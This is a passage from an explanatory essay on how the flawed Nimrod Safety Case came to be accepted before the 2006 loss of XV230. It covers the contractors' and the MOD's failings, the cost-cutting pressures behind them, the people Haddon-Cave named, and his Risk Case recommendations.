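That shortcut doesn't work with the recorded leaks. If all 400 couplings were equally likely to leak and the fleet flew the assumed 10,000 hours, the eight or nine couplings in the dry bay would together leak about once in 18,000 hours. To stay within the target, fewer than one in 55 of those leaks could end in the loss of the aircraft, even with no other hazard on board. An engineer would then need proof that something stopped a leak from becoming a fire.

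### The evidence of mitigation

The safety case gave three reasons why a leak would not become a fatal fire. It said that the duct was hot only during engine start, that insulation covered it, and that the zone had fire detection and suppression. In fact, the duct was hot for most of the flight, the insulation had gaps and the suppression system did not exist, so only chance kept a leak in the bay from becoming a fire. Invented figures show how much protection the three safeguards could have given if they had been real. If the duct had been hot for one-eightieth of each flight, insulation had kept fuel off the metal nine times in ten, and the suppression system had put out nine fires in ten, only one leak in 8,000 would have destroyed the aircraft, which is far better than one in 55.

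The claim about the suppression system should have been the easiest to check, because an inspector who looked into the bay could have seen that it had no detectors or extinguishers. Somebody may have applied a general statement about the aircraft to a compartment it did not fit, or the people who wrote about the mitigation may not have been those who inspected the bay. Either way, nobody compared the statement with the bay. Jones and Wilson took from the review the rule that an analyst should support any such claim with a reference to the maintenance manual or a letter from the design company.

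A false claim about fire detection and suppression does more harm than a false claim about the duct. Detection and suppression are the last defence, so a reader who believes they work can worry less about leaks and hot metal. The Military Aviation Authority similarly says that the claim could have discouraged further hard thinking about the fire.

BAE Systems' own history contained the information needed to correct its error about the duct. The statement that the duct ran only at engine start had been true until about 1979, so analysts working from the original design would make this mistake. Haddon-Cave complained that safety cases for old aircraft often amounted to "archaeological exercises" in decades-old documents, and in this case the analysis missed the later change. Jones and Wilson advise a new physical survey of the whole aircraft when the type is old and its modification records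 are patchy, which they say is likely to cost less than repairing the paper evidence.

The insulation claim was weak because it amounted to saying that the outside of the duct would be cooler than the air inside, which is true of any insulated pipe. The analyst needed to know whether the surface was too cool to ignite fuel. With air at 400 °C inside, a surface 100 degrees cooler would still have been hot enough to ignite it. To be useful, the claim needed to give the surface temperature, the ignition temperature of the fuel, and the condition of the insulation on aircraft in service.

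### Open and Unclassified hazards

According to Haddon-Cave, BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards Open and 30% Unclassified; the Military Aviation Authority puts the Unclassified share at "over 30%". A hazard was Open if its analysis was unfinished and Unclassified if nobody had graded its risk, so a hazard could be both, as H73 was.

In the log, 40% of the hazards were Open and 30% were Unclassified, but some were both. The share that lacked a finished analysis, a grade, or both was therefore between 40%, if every Unclassified hazard was also Open, and nearly 70%, if hardly any were.

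An Open entry is acceptable while the work continues, but to be useful it has to identify the question that still needs an answer. For H73, an engineer could have written that the team did not know how long the duct stayed hot in flight or whether the bay had a fire detector, and a telephone call to Kinloss would have settled both. Haddon-Cave found that many of the entries carried only vague recommendations for "further work".

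The Unclassified entries also made it harder to decide what to work on first, because a catastrophic hazard without a grade looks the same in the log as a trivial one without a grade. H73 was one of many unfinished entries, but its severity alone should have put it near the top of the list, even while its likelihood was unknown.

BAE Systems left its work on H73 unfinished, which doubt about the cause of the accident does not excuse. In 2004 the company gave its customer the impression that it had completed the task, without disclosing how many hazards remained Open and Unclassified. When the review came out, BAE Systems responded that "the cause of the accident will never finally be determined", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*.

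## How an unfinished safety case was accepted

In 2004 BAE Systems delivered its part of the Nimrod Safety Case with 40% of the hazards still Open. Before the safety case could count as finished, BAE Systems' managers had to release the work, QinetiQ had to review it as independent adviser, and the Nimrod Integrated Project Team (IPT) had to accept it and then settle the remaining risks itself. Any of them could have stopped the process by counting the Open entries, but none did, and Hazard H73, the fire risk from the hot duct, was graded "Tolerable".

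Most of the £400,000 cost of the safety case probably went to the manufacturer, BAE Systems, since Haddon-Cave has said that it charged "several hundred thousand pounds".

Haddon-Cave's speeches simplify the story told in his report. In 2017 he said that the MOD had "entirely outsourced" the safety case, and that the handover and signature took place in a PowerPoint session "on a warm afternoon". His report describes more than one handover meeting, followed by a third phase that the IPT carried out itself. The report is the better guide, and the difference affects who is to blame, because the MOD's own staff, not a contractor, gave H73 its final grade.

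### The handover meetings

BAE Systems' managers knew the state of the hazard log when they met their customer in 2004. Haddon-Cave found that they gave the IPT and QinetiQ the impression that the task was complete and ready for the customer to sign off. He also found that the company "deliberately did not disclose" how many hazards it had left Open and Unclassified.

This charge is more serious than the errors in the analysis. An engineer can get a leak rate wrong through haste or ignorance, but Haddon-Cave concluded that the company had withheld something it knew, so he questioned its ethical culture. He placed primary responsibility on three of its managers: the Chief Airworthiness Engineer, the Task Leader, and the Flight Systems and Avionics Manager. Because the Chief Airworthiness Engineer was among them, the company had little chance of correcting itself before it delivered the work.

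BAE Systems could properly have handed over unfinished hazards if it had said so to the IPT. The RAF held some of the missing information, such as how long crews ran the cooling pack on a patrol, so BAE Systems could reasonably have passed those questions back. If the IPT had known that two in five hazards were unfinished, it could have refused the work, paid for more, or told crews to leave the cooling pack off until somebody had assessed H73.

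The customer's side could have discovered the problem by asking how many hazards were closed, but the people at the meetings were poorly prepared to ask. Haddon-Cave found that the IPT had let "a relatively junior person" manage the project without adequate supervision, and that QinetiQ had sent someone with an inadequate briefing to the critical meeting. In his 2013 speech he warned that consensus in safety meetings gives false comfort, and said he strongly believed in having a "Mr Awkward at the back of the room".

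Haddon-Cave accepted that BAE Systems had lulled the Nimrod Integrated Project Team (IPT) and QinetiQ into a false sense of security. He still found that the IPT bore "substantial responsibility" for the failure, the same words he used for BAE Systems, and that QinetiQ bore "a share". BAE Systems had misled them in a meeting, but it had also given them written reports that they could check.

### QinetiQ's signature

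QinetiQ signed off the work without having read any of BAE Systems' reports. Haddon-Cave found that this broke the relevant regulations and standards, and he called QinetiQ's approach "fundamentally lax and compliant". He held its Task Manager and Technical Assurance Manager primarily responsible.

Under MOD procedure, one signatory to a safety case report may be agreeing that it fairly represents the situation, as far as he or she knows. Another may be asserting that it meets the requirements of policy and good practice, and a third may be accepting responsibility for the risk. None of them can do this honestly without having read the report.

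QinetiQ could have discovered that the safety case was incomplete without reading all of it. Because 40% of the hazards were Open, checking five at random would have given a 92% chance of finding at least one Open hazard, and checking ten would have raised that to over 99%. A sensible reviewer would have started with the hazards that could destroy the aircraft, and should have reached H73 quickly.

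Haddon-Cave thought that QinetiQ should also have checked the evidence for hazards that BAE Systems had closed, although this would have taken longer. He criticised QinetiQ for not making sure that BAE Systems had graded risks properly and included evidence of mitigation in its reports. Checking the evidence might have exposed the false claim that the zone containing the duct had fire detection and suppression.

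QinetiQ also never clarified its role. If the IPT expected QinetiQ to look for faults as an auditor, while QinetiQ expected only to answer questions as an adviser, each could attend the same meeting and assume that somebody else was checking. That would explain why QinetiQ's representative asked so little, but it does not explain the signature, which was a claim to have checked.

### The auditor and the plan

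A recognised way for MOD projects to avoid this confusion was to appoint an Independent Safety Adviser, a specialist who audited the safety case and had no part in producing it. Haddon-Cave found that the IPT "failed properly to appoint" one for the Nimrod. The gap may have been harder to notice because QinetiQ, which people called an independent adviser, already attended the meetings.

Properly appointing an auditor would have given one person the duty to read the reports and the standing to object. The IPT had reason to want the case closed, and BAE Systems had reason to want its work accepted, but an auditor would have gained nothing by agreeing with either.

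In his 2017 speech, Haddon-Cave recalled evidence given to Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash. Major Holden, a former railway inspector, had told Cullen that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. An auditor who worked this way on the Nimrod project might have confirmed only that BAE Systems had delivered a report for each phase. The lack of an adviser therefore mattered only if that adviser would have read the hazard log and, preferably, inspected the dry bay.

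Haddon-Cave also found that the IPT did not follow its own safety management plan. Such a plan sets out who will do the safety work, who will review it and what approvals it needs, which settles these questions before anyone is under pressure to finish. A team that has already agreed what a complete safety case must contain can check the contractor's work against that list. Without such a list, a team tends to accept the contractor's judgement of what is complete, and this put BAE Systems in a position to mislead its customer simply by presenting the work as finished.

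### The customer's signature

The IPT signed off BAE Systems' work in 2004, although its staff had not carefully read or otherwise checked the company's reports. Haddon-Cave wrote that the team had "outsourced its thinking". He held IPT leader George Baber, the Head of Air Vehicle and the Safety Manager primarily responsible. In *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, the review's chapter on the MOD's organisation, he accepted that demands for savings had distracted Baber and Wing Commander Michael Eagles from the safety case, but he did not excuse them.

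On paper, the work had now passed checks by BAE Systems, QinetiQ and the IPT. Several checks are much stronger than one only if each reviewer examines the work independently. If each reviewer misses a flaw like this one time in ten, three working independently will all miss it one time in a thousand, but if two of them simply trust the first, all three will miss it one time in ten. The extra signatures then increase confidence without making the flaw more likely to be caught. The Nimrod reviews were closer to the second situation, because QinetiQ and the IPT both relied on what BAE Systems told them.

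Haddon-Cave found that the people involved generally thought the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. A reviewer who believes this has little reason to read a long report closely. The flying record was weaker evidence than it looked, because crews had seldom refuelled in flight for most of those years.

### How H73 became "Tolerable"

The IPT had another opportunity in the third phase. BAE Systems' silence at the meetings was no longer an obstacle, because the team was working through the risks the company had left outstanding and so must have known about them. Haddon-Cave found that the IPT sentenced these risks on a "manifestly inadequate, flawed and unrealistic basis" and graded H73 as Tolerable "when it plainly was not".

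Engineers usually classify the risk from a hazard with a grid that has the severity of the accident on one side and its likelihood on the other. The square where the two meet gives the class of risk. A fire that destroys an aircraft is in the worst category of severity, so its risk can be classed as tolerable only if the fire is very unlikely.

Baber's evidence to the inquest in May 2008 fits this account. He said that an explosion in the dry bay had been graded "improbable", Army Technology reported. He thought the grade should have been higher, which would have called for further action. "Improbable" describes the likelihood and "Tolerable" the class of risk, so the two terms do not conflict, and the first probably led to the second.

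One likely source of the "improbable" rating is the safety case, which used the word for leaks from the fuel pipes. Anyone who accepted that description could grade the fire hazard without asking about the duct. But the IPT supported the aircraft in service, so it should have been the first to doubt the description.

Accounts differ on when the grading took place. *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)* reproduces a BBC report in which Baber told the inquest that participants identified and categorised hazards at a meeting in August 2004. Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had left H73 Unclassified, and he placed the IPT's sentencing after the IPT had signed off the company's work. The August meeting may have produced a provisional view of the likelihood, which the IPT later adopted, or Baber may have been describing the two stages as one. Haddon-Cave had nearly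 two years to examine the matter, so his order of events deserves more weight than a news summary of oral evidence. In both accounts, the IPT took part in the grading.

Baber also told the inquest that they would not have passed the Nimrod as safe to fly had they known then what they knew by 2008. This is a fair defence for some of what investigators learned after the crash, such as how refuelling affected the pressure in the couplings, but a poor one for H73, because the people at Kinloss could have supplied the missing facts at the time. Haddon-Cave said very few of them knew the safety case existed.

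The IPT could also have left H73 marked "Open", as BAE Systems had it, until somebody finished the analysis. Instead, the IPT graded the hazard "Tolerable" without that analysis, and anyone who consulted the log afterwards would have seen a decision instead of an open question.

### The warning from XV227

The duct on XV227 ruptured in November 2004, about three months after the August meeting and four months before the safety case was finished in March 2005. The IPT therefore learned of the rupture while it was still working on the case. Either it had already graded the fire risk, H73, as Tolerable and still had time to change the grade, or it chose that grade after the rupture.

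The damage to XV227 showed that a failed duct could start fuel leaks beside it without any warning to the crew. That contradicted the argument that H73 was under control, whatever the chance of another rupture. The grade could still have been defended, because one rupture in 25 years is weak evidence of how often ducts burst and could be considered rare.

Reopening the entry would have been ordinary practice by today's standards. The Ministry of Defence's *SMP11. Hazard Log*, guidance written after the Nimrod work, requires a project to keep its log for the life of the system and review it regularly. Engineers must close and mark a hazard that no longer applies rather than delete it, so that a later reader can find it and question the decision. Under this approach, the incident report from XV227 should have prompted an engineer to check H73. Cullen had expressed the wider idea more than a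 decade before 2004, when he described the safety case as part of a continuing dialogue.

The IPT may have had another warning at about the same time. Graham Knight, whose son Ben died in the crash as XV230's weapons systems operator, spent over a year investigating it through freedom of information requests. According to Defense Industry Daily's *Coroner Delivers Scathing Indictment of UK Nimrod Fleet, Procedures*, he said that BAE Systems had recommended fitting fire detection systems to the fleet two years before the accident. That would have been about September 2004, in the middle of the handover. If he is right and the recommendation covered the dry bay, engineers at BAE Systems knew that the bay lacked a protection that the safety case credited it with. The claim rests on his account alone, so it is weak evidence against either the company or the IPT.

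### The replies

The MOD and the two companies responded differently when Haddon-Cave's report came out in October 2009. Bob Ainsworth, the Defence Secretary, apologised again on behalf of the MOD and the RAF and said the review had identified "key areas where we have failed in our duty", according to the press notice on WiredGov.

BAE Systems raised the doubt about the cause of the accident in an emailed statement, but a fuller reply appears in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*. This reply seems to be from BAE Systems, because it concerns work on the Nimrod safety review between 2001 and 2004, when the company carried out its two phases. The company acknowledged "a number of failings in our application of our internal processes and procedures", accepted full responsibility for them and apologised unreservedly.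 It said it had made improvements while the review was under way.

The company apologised without qualification, but only for failing to apply its internal procedures. That could cover rushed inspections, wrong leak rates and missing grades, but it does not obviously cover Haddon-Cave's finding that the company had deliberately withheld the number of unfinished hazards from its customer. The company also did not accept in this statement his central conclusion that better work would have saved the aircraft.

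In an emailed statement quoted by Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, QinetiQ said it wanted time to digest the Haddon-Cave report before replying in detail, and promised to "seek to learn from all that the report says". It neither accepted nor disputed the finding that its staff had signed for reports they had not read.

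## Why the organisations did not catch the errors

Haddon-Cave gave two reasons why qualified engineers at BAE Systems, QinetiQ and the Nimrod IPT did not stop an unfinished safety case. They assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. The Ministry of Defence had also been cutting costs and reorganising since 1998, which weakened its supervision of airworthiness and distracted the people responsible for it.

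### The belief that the Nimrod was safe

The assumption that the Nimrod was already safe changed what the engineers looked for. According to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, their task became to show from documents that the aircraft was safe, when they should have been looking for gaps in its safety. Engineers who search old design files for evidence of safety will find plenty on any aircraft that has flown for decades.

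The assumption that the Nimrod was safe also made an incomplete report seem harmless. Chris Lowe, BAE Systems' chief airworthiness engineer, hoped that the project would raise his standing and bring the company new business. In passages quoted in The Independent's *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash*, Haddon-Cave concluded that Lowe cared more about delivering an impressive-looking set of reports on time than about their content because he, like most others, assumed that the aircraft was safe. This assumption is not the only explanation of BAE Systems' conduct, since commercial ambition was a sufficient motive for hiding the gaps. It explains more about QinetiQ and the IPT, whose staff approved the reports without reading them properly.

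In his 2013 speech, Haddon-Cave listed two related assumptions and called each a "big mistake". People thought that the MOD's safety system must work because it was complex, and that they could relax once the original manufacturer had the safety case.

### What 30 years of flying could prove

The Nimrod's long flying record was evidence that no fault was destroying an aircraft every year or two, because everyone would have known about such a fault long before 2001. The record provided much less information about a fault that destroys one aircraft in several decades.

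Suppose, for illustration, that the fleet flew 10,000 hours a year for 30 years, or 300,000 hours in all, without a fire like XV230's. If such fires happen at an average rate of *r* per hour, the chance of seeing none in *t* hours is e^(−*rt*). At one fire per million hours, the MOD's present target for losses from all causes, the chance of a clean record is 74%. At one fire per 300,000 hours, more than three times the target from this cause alone, it is still 37%. A clean record is therefore only twice as likely at the first rate as at the second. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate was below one per million hours would take about three million hours without a fire, or 300 years at 10,000 hours a year.

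This calculation overstates the evidence that the Nimrod was safe because it treats all flying hours as equally dangerous. The overflow from the No. 1 tank threatened the aircraft only on sorties with air-to-air refuelling, which had long been rare. If one hour in a hundred came from such sorties, the relevant record was 3,000 hours, which could rule out, with the same confidence, only rates above one fire per 1,000 hours of such flying. The years before about 1979, when the duct was hot only during engine starts, also provide little evidence about the risk to an aircraft whose duct stayed hot on patrol.

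The Nimrod's safety record looked clean partly because it included only aircraft losses. Crews and mechanics had dealt with fuel leaks since the 1970s, and Haddon-Cave said that this history "did not ring alarm bells". He called this the "normalisation of deviance", in which people come to accept a fault because it has not led to disaster. A leak that did not catch fire seemed to confirm that leaks were harmless, though it showed only that the fuel had not touched hot metal that time. He found the same habit in NASA's management of the Space Shuttle before the loss of *Columbia*, along with what he called "success-engendered optimism".

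### The warning of 1998

The RAF had reason to distrust the Nimrod's record three years before work on the safety case began. In 1997 two senior officers asked the Inspectorate of Flight Safety, the RAF's independent safety inspectors, to review the fleet. The resulting Nimrod Airworthiness Review Team reported on 24 July 1998. It found too few staff, declining experience and poor morale. The Nimrod force was trying to keep up its historical level of activity with far fewer people and fewer serviceable aircraft, which the team likened to getting "a quart out of a pint pot". Most of the team's other concerns stemmed from the conflict between shrinking resources and steady or rising demands. It called for highly attentive management to notice threats to safe standards early.

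In *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*, Haddon-Cave quotes the notes of a meeting that September to discuss the report, which dismissed the concerns as uninformed and emotive "crew-room level" comment without substantive evidence. A briefing paper the next month expressed regret that some of the content reflected "crewroom gossip/whinges rather than factual data". Haddon-Cave thought the warnings very prescient, and heard many of the same complaints from the rank and file when he visited Kinloss in 2008.

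The passages he quotes concern people and workload, not the dry bay or the hot duct, so acting on them would not have led anyone directly to the fire hazard. But they did show that the conditions behind the Nimrod's good record were changing, which undermined any argument based on that record. The demand for factual data was also a poor reason to dismiss these concerns, because the officials could have ordered somebody to collect the data, starting with the trend in fuel leaks.

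### The 20% target

The 1998 Strategic Defence Review merged the logistics branches of the Army, Navy and RAF into the Defence Logistics Organisation, which opened on 1 April 2000 with about 43,000 people and included the Integrated Project Teams (IPTs) for aircraft in service. Its first chief, General Sir Sam Cowan, announced a "Strategic Goal" of cutting output costs, the full cost of what the organisation delivered, by 20% in five years. This came on top of a 3% cut in the defence budget over three years and an assumed 3% a year in efficiency savings. The MOD deducted expected savings from budgets at the start of the year, so a team that failed to find them ran short of money.

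Cowan told Haddon-Cave that the 20% figure came "entirely from me" and could have been 15% or 25%. He had made no overall assessment of the risks before announcing it. He defended the target as aspirational and said that better ways of working would produce the savings and that staff would assess the risk of each measure as it came up.

Haddon-Cave rejected this. Managers had taken the target as an order, whatever Cowan intended. Assessing each measure separately also missed the combined effect of the more than 900 cost-saving initiatives the organisation had launched by mid-2002. The people who had to devise and report on these initiatives had other duties as well. Nuclear operators had been formally required since April 2000 to assess how reorganisation might affect safety. The MOD did not introduce a similar rule until 2006, but Haddon-Cave thought that responsible leadership required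 the assessment even without one.

Air Chief Marshal Sir Malcolm Pledger succeeded Cowan in September 2002. Nearly half the time had gone, and the organisation had achieved only 5.6 of the 20 percentage points of savings required. Pledger, a career helicopter pilot, told the inquiry that he did not think he was fully qualified for the job and had "no idea" whether he could meet the target, but felt he had to "salute smartly and get on with it". He accelerated the savings while British forces prepared to invade Iraq, and the organisation accepted McKinsey's recommendation to cut staff by 20–40%. Its 2003 business plan listed 12 main risks, none related to safety.

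There is some direct evidence that the shortage of money affected safety. In the organisation's safety report for 2003, staff wrote that some modifications to improve airworthiness had not gone ahead for lack of funds. They also wrote that nobody had compromised the aircraft's airworthiness, so the report is better evidence that risk was growing than that the fleet was already unsafe.

### The lost posts and audits

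In the 1990s the RAF's Chief Engineer, an officer of air marshal's rank or above, was responsible for the airworthiness of every RAF fleet. A wing commander and four squadron leaders worked full-time as auditors, examining engineering decisions as well as procedures. The Chief Engineer also held formal reviews at which officers had to defend the airworthiness of their aircraft, and a former official recalled that those who did not know their fleets would be harshly criticised.

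The MOD abolished the post of Chief Engineer in 2000. The formal reviews stopped, and full audits did not properly return until late 2005. In between, auditors concentrated on whether teams had followed procedures. The Chief Engineer had also chaired the group that monitored the airworthiness of fixed-wing aircraft, but by January 2004 its chairman was a group captain, the same rank as George Baber, the IPT leader. Baber reported successively to a navigator, a supply officer and a pilot, and did not have an engineer as his immediate superior until 2005.

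Haddon-Cave lists ten changes that weakened the system, but not all of them came early enough to affect the safety case, which the IPT finished in March 2005. The MOD removed the two-star tier of airworthiness responsibility above Baber on 1 April 2005. Baber said this made him feel "abandoned", but by then he had accepted BAE Systems' work and his team had graded H73. The Chief Engineer's post and the old audits had disappeared early enough to affect the safety case, as had some of the technical support for analysing maintenance data, which the MOD reduced in 2004. Haddon-Cave conceded that it was hard to identify the effect of any single change, though he had no doubt about their combined effect.

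### The load on the IPT leader

Baber's team handled engineering, spares, contracts and budgets for the Nimrod, and also looked after the Battle of Britain Memorial Flight, the RAF's historic display aircraft. It had to support two wars while finding savings, and to keep the MR2 flying beyond its planned retirement in 2006 because the replacement, the MRA4, was years late. Haddon-Cave thought that without that delay XV230 would probably have been out of service by the time of the crash.

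The letter that gave Baber his authority over airworthiness in November 2003 strongly emphasised the savings and reorganisation programme. Airworthiness came in the last of its 31 paragraphs.

Baber was also his own project engineer, a common arrangement for leaders with engineering qualifications. A leader has to deliver on time and within budget, while a project engineer has to insist on safety even when that causes delay, so Baber had to settle the conflict between the two jobs alone.

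Wing Commander Michael Eagles, the Nimrod project team's head of air vehicle, was preoccupied with negotiating support contracts and left the safety case to Frank Walsh, the civilian safety manager. Haddon-Cave judged Walsh too inexperienced to run it. This delegation affected the safety case more directly than the reorganisation's other effects, because Walsh assessed hazards himself.

### How strong the link is

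Haddon-Cave concluded that organisational pressures were a significant cause of the loss, partly because they distracted Baber and Eagles from the safety case. There is good evidence that both men were distracted, including the 2003 letter and testimony from several officials. It is harder to show that they would have read the reports if they had been less busy.

Baber found time for some airworthiness work. In December 2004, when officials were considering abolishing the fixed-wing airworthiness group, he successfully argued for keeping it and wrote that airworthiness "should have primacy in all that we do". He had a growing reputation for knowing airworthiness procedure. Haddon-Cave accused him of being keener to advertise the Nimrod Safety Case as the first for an old aircraft than to make sure it was right. This suggests that he trusted procedure too much, as well as being short of time.

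The assumption that the Nimrod was safe explains more of the failures than the MOD's cuts do, because people at BAE Systems, QinetiQ and the MOD shared it. The cuts help to explain why nobody at the MOD caught the companies' mistakes, but they cannot explain why BAE Systems hid its unfinished work on the hazards or why QinetiQ approved the work without reading it.

Better supervision than Baber's team received might have caught the errors. In February 2004 auditors called the team's safety management system "comprehensive and robust". In September 2005, six months after the safety case was complete, other auditors praised its management of the data in its electronic hazard log, which by then contained the wrong grade for H73. Baber had also told the airworthiness group in June 2003 that QinetiQ was the independent safety assessor, but Haddon-Cave found that the IPT had never properly appointed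 it. He cited these reassurances as grounds for not blaming Baber's superiors, one of whom was responsible for about 25 teams.

The auditors of the 1990s might have looked further, because they examined decisions. A Chief Engineer questioning Baber in 2004 could have asked how many hazards were still open. But the Nimrod had the hot duct and the overflow valve throughout the 1990s, and the old system did not remove that danger either.

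### The people named

The Independent summarised Haddon-Cave's charges against each of the ten people he named.

| Person | Role | Main criticism |
|---|---|---|
| General Sir Sam Cowan | Chief of Defence Logistics, 1999–2002 | Set the 20% target without enough thought for its effects |
| Air Chief Marshal Sir Malcolm Pledger | Chief of Defence Logistics, 2002–2004 | Pressed on without questioning whether the target was realistic |
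| George Baber | Leader, Nimrod IPT | "Fundamental failure of leadership" over the safety case |
| Michael Eagles | Head of Air Vehicle, Nimrod IPT | Delegated the project "wholesale" to Walsh |
| Frank Walsh | Safety Manager, Nimrod IPT | Assessed hazards in a "slapdash" way and covered over his mistakes |
| Chris Lowe | Chief Airworthiness Engineer, BAE Systems | Most responsible for the project's poor planning, management and execution |
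| Richard Oldfield | Task Leader, BAE Systems | Did not admit to large gaps in the analysis |
| Eric Prince | Flight Systems and Avionics Manager, BAE Systems | Was prepared to let the customer be misled about the work |
| Martyn Mahy | Task Manager, QinetiQ | Signed off, or approved signing off, reports he had not read |
| Colin Blagrove | Technical Assurance Manager, QinetiQ | Failed to stop QinetiQ from signing inappropriately |

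Haddon-Cave softened some of these judgements. He said that Pledger had inherited "a poisoned chalice", and that the IPT should never have left Walsh to run the project with so little supervision.

Baber had been promoted to air commodore and, in the summer of 2006, had become the MOD's first Director Air Safety. When the review came out in 2009, the Defence Secretary told the Commons that Baber and Eagles had moved to posts with no responsibility for safety. The RAF began investigating both men's conduct that December. *An RAF officer faces court martial over Nimrod deaths* (Bureau of Investigative Journalism, March 2011) reported that investigators had found enough evidence to charge Baber, who had retired that January, and would refer his case to prosecutors. Eagles was still under investigation.

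Neither man faced a court martial. Owen reported the following year, in *Silence thwarts justice for Nimrod victims*, that the family of Ben Knight, one of the dead, had learned there was no "realistic prospect" of convicting Baber. Ben's mother, Trish Knight, wrote in a book about the crash that an investigator had told the family that Baber answered "no comment" to every question. She also wrote that BAE Systems staff had sent identical letters declining to help. The company replied that its employees had no legal obligation to take part.

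Trish Knight's account is partisan and second-hand, because she wanted a prosecution and was repeating what an investigator had told her. Baber was entitled to stay silent, and his silence is not evidence of guilt. No criminal court or court martial tested Haddon-Cave's findings against him or anyone else on the list.

### Whether the decline began earlier

The main challenge to the list comes from a campaign website that defends the named MOD officers and is therefore a party to the dispute. *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)* traces the airworthiness failings to an RAF supply policy of 1987, issued in January 1988, and argues that Haddon-Cave disregarded the evidence for it. *Formal notifications of systemic airworthiness failings*, on the same site, adds that the RAF cut its direct airworthiness budget by 28% three times in a row from 1991, which would have left 37% of the original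 budget. The cuts would have fallen in the time of Air Chief Marshal Sir Michael Alcock, a Chief Engineer whom Haddon-Cave praised for the RAF's "golden period" of airworthiness.

For details of the cuts, the campaigners cite a submission to Lord Philip's review of the 1994 crash of an RAF Chinook helicopter on the Mull of Kintyre. The submission is its writer's argument, not a finding by Lord Philip. They also cite a 1992 report by an official Chinook airworthiness team, which would be better evidence, but only for one of the three cuts. Another page, *Airworthiness delegation*, reproduces a letter in which Alcock ordered a subordinate to act on any doubt about airworthiness and to keep him informed. The letter shows that he accepted the duty, not that he neglected it. Cowan's letter of authority in 1999 contained a very similar instruction.

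The best evidence for an earlier date is in Haddon-Cave's own chapter. The 1998 review team wrote that its findings agreed with those of flight safety surveys over the previous two years. The RAF had begun to lose flight safety staff in 1996, and cuts after the Cold War had built up a backlog of unfunded commitments during the 1990s. The decline was therefore probably under way before the Strategic Defence Review, and the "golden period" was probably not as good as Haddon-Cave's witnesses remembered. This evidence does not confirm the campaigners' claim about the 1987 policy.

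If the system was already weak before Cowan set his savings target, people whom Haddon-Cave did not name would share the blame, but this would not clear Cowan. The charge against him was that he set a large target without assessing how it might affect safety, and a weak system gave him more reason to make that assessment. The campaigners' claim that his savings had little or no effect on airworthiness also conflicts with the 2003 safety report, in which his organisation's staff described improvements they could not afford. The campaigners' complaint that the named people had no right of reply is weak too, since Haddon-Cave wrote to those people before publication and printed long extracts from Cowan's and Pledger's evidence.

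Their defence of Baber is stronger. They argue that his predecessors should have left him an up-to-date safety case, and that by commissioning one he did more than they had. That is a fair point about the predecessors, none of whom appears on the list. However, commissioning the work did not excuse Baber from checking it, and Haddon-Cave criticised him for how he supervised and approved it.

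## What the review recommended and what the military changed

Haddon-Cave wanted the MOD to keep writing safety cases, but he thought the military's had deteriorated into "paper safety", documents that assert safety without improving it or testing the claim. His report proposed a different kind of safety case, called a Risk Case, with a regulator to audit it and named commanders who would answer for the risks in it. The government replied on 16 December 2009, seven weeks after the review came out, and accepted most of the plan but rejected the new name. In 2017 Haddon-Cave still called safety cases "invaluable" in the right hands.

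### The Risk Case

Haddon-Cave hoped that calling the document a Risk Case would turn its writers' attention to managing risk. He had found that military safety cases argued that an aircraft was safe when they should have examined why a hazard might make it unsafe. He agreed with Tim Kelly and John McDermid, colleagues at York, that no system is absolutely safe and that operators normally receive one with limitations on its use. They thought the document should argue that the risks are under control and point out where more work is needed. On that approach, it should have listed Hazard H73, the fire risk from the hot duct, as unfinished work.

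Haddon-Cave also proposed a new definition to replace the one in Defence Standard 00-56: "A Risk case is reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP". This is easier to remember than the Standard's "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", but it gives a sceptical reader less to check because it mentions neither argument nor evidence. It also omits the separate test of whether the risk is tolerable. In 2005 the Nimrod IPT might well have claimed reasonable confirmation about H73. The new definition could have an effect only alongside his other recommendations.

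The review recommended that the MOD write safety cases itself. Project teams routinely paid consultants who might never have seen the aircraft, and in some firms secretaries had prepared the documents. An assistant chief inspector of railways had similarly told Lord Cullen's Ladbroke Grove inquiry that using outside consultants was "completely ineffective". This criticism fits BAE Systems less well, since the company had inherited the Nimrod's design and knew it better than any consultant could, though it lacked knowledge of how crews used the aircraft.

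The recommendation that most directly addressed the cause of the accident was that front-line operators and maintainers should have a major role in writing and maintaining the safety case. Sir Clive Loader, then Commander-in-Chief of Air Command, had argued for this in his comments on the Board of Inquiry's report. He wrote that air and ground crews know most about how an aircraft flies and have the greatest personal interest in its safety. The consultancy Entec had also argued, in a report to Cullen, that employees who help write a safety case are more committed to it than those who only hear about it.

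Haddon-Cave wanted a single Risk Case for each type of aircraft, kept up to date throughout the aircraft's life, with one register that graded equipment and operating risks to life on the same scale. The Nimrod's fire hazard combined an equipment risk (a leaking coupling) with an operating risk (running the cooling pack during refuelling), so an engineer who knew about only one of them could reasonably underestimate the danger.

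### The six principles

Haddon-Cave summed up his advice on writing a Risk Case in six principles, whose initials spell SHAPED. Most of them address one of the dozen shortcomings he listed in military safety cases.

| Principle | Shortcoming it answers |
|---|---|
| Succinct | Long and repetitive reports, sometimes padded to justify the invoice |
| Home-grown | Consultants with little practical knowledge of the aircraft |
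| Accessible | Documents on shelves or in databases that front-line staff could not easily reach |
| Proportionate | Costs out of scale with the risk, and as much attention to trivial hazards as to catastrophic ones |
| Easy to understand | Obscure language |
| Document-lite | Elaborate searches through design paperwork from decades past |

A short report has less room for evidence, and the Nimrod Safety Case failed partly because it cited evidence that was wrong. In his railway report, Cullen had suggested that a safety case need not contain the detailed assessment of every risk if it identifies the methods used and refers the reader to the details. A reviewer could read such a document in an afternoon and then check the entries that mattered. If BAE Systems had delivered a two-page summary in 2004 giving the number of Open hazards, QinetiQ's representative could hardly have missed that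 number.

The six principles do not address every problem on the list. Safety cases for old aircraft described the original design and ignored wear, so Haddon-Cave separately recommended more attention to ageing. The principles also do not address superficial audits, and fixing those required a better auditor.

### The new regulator

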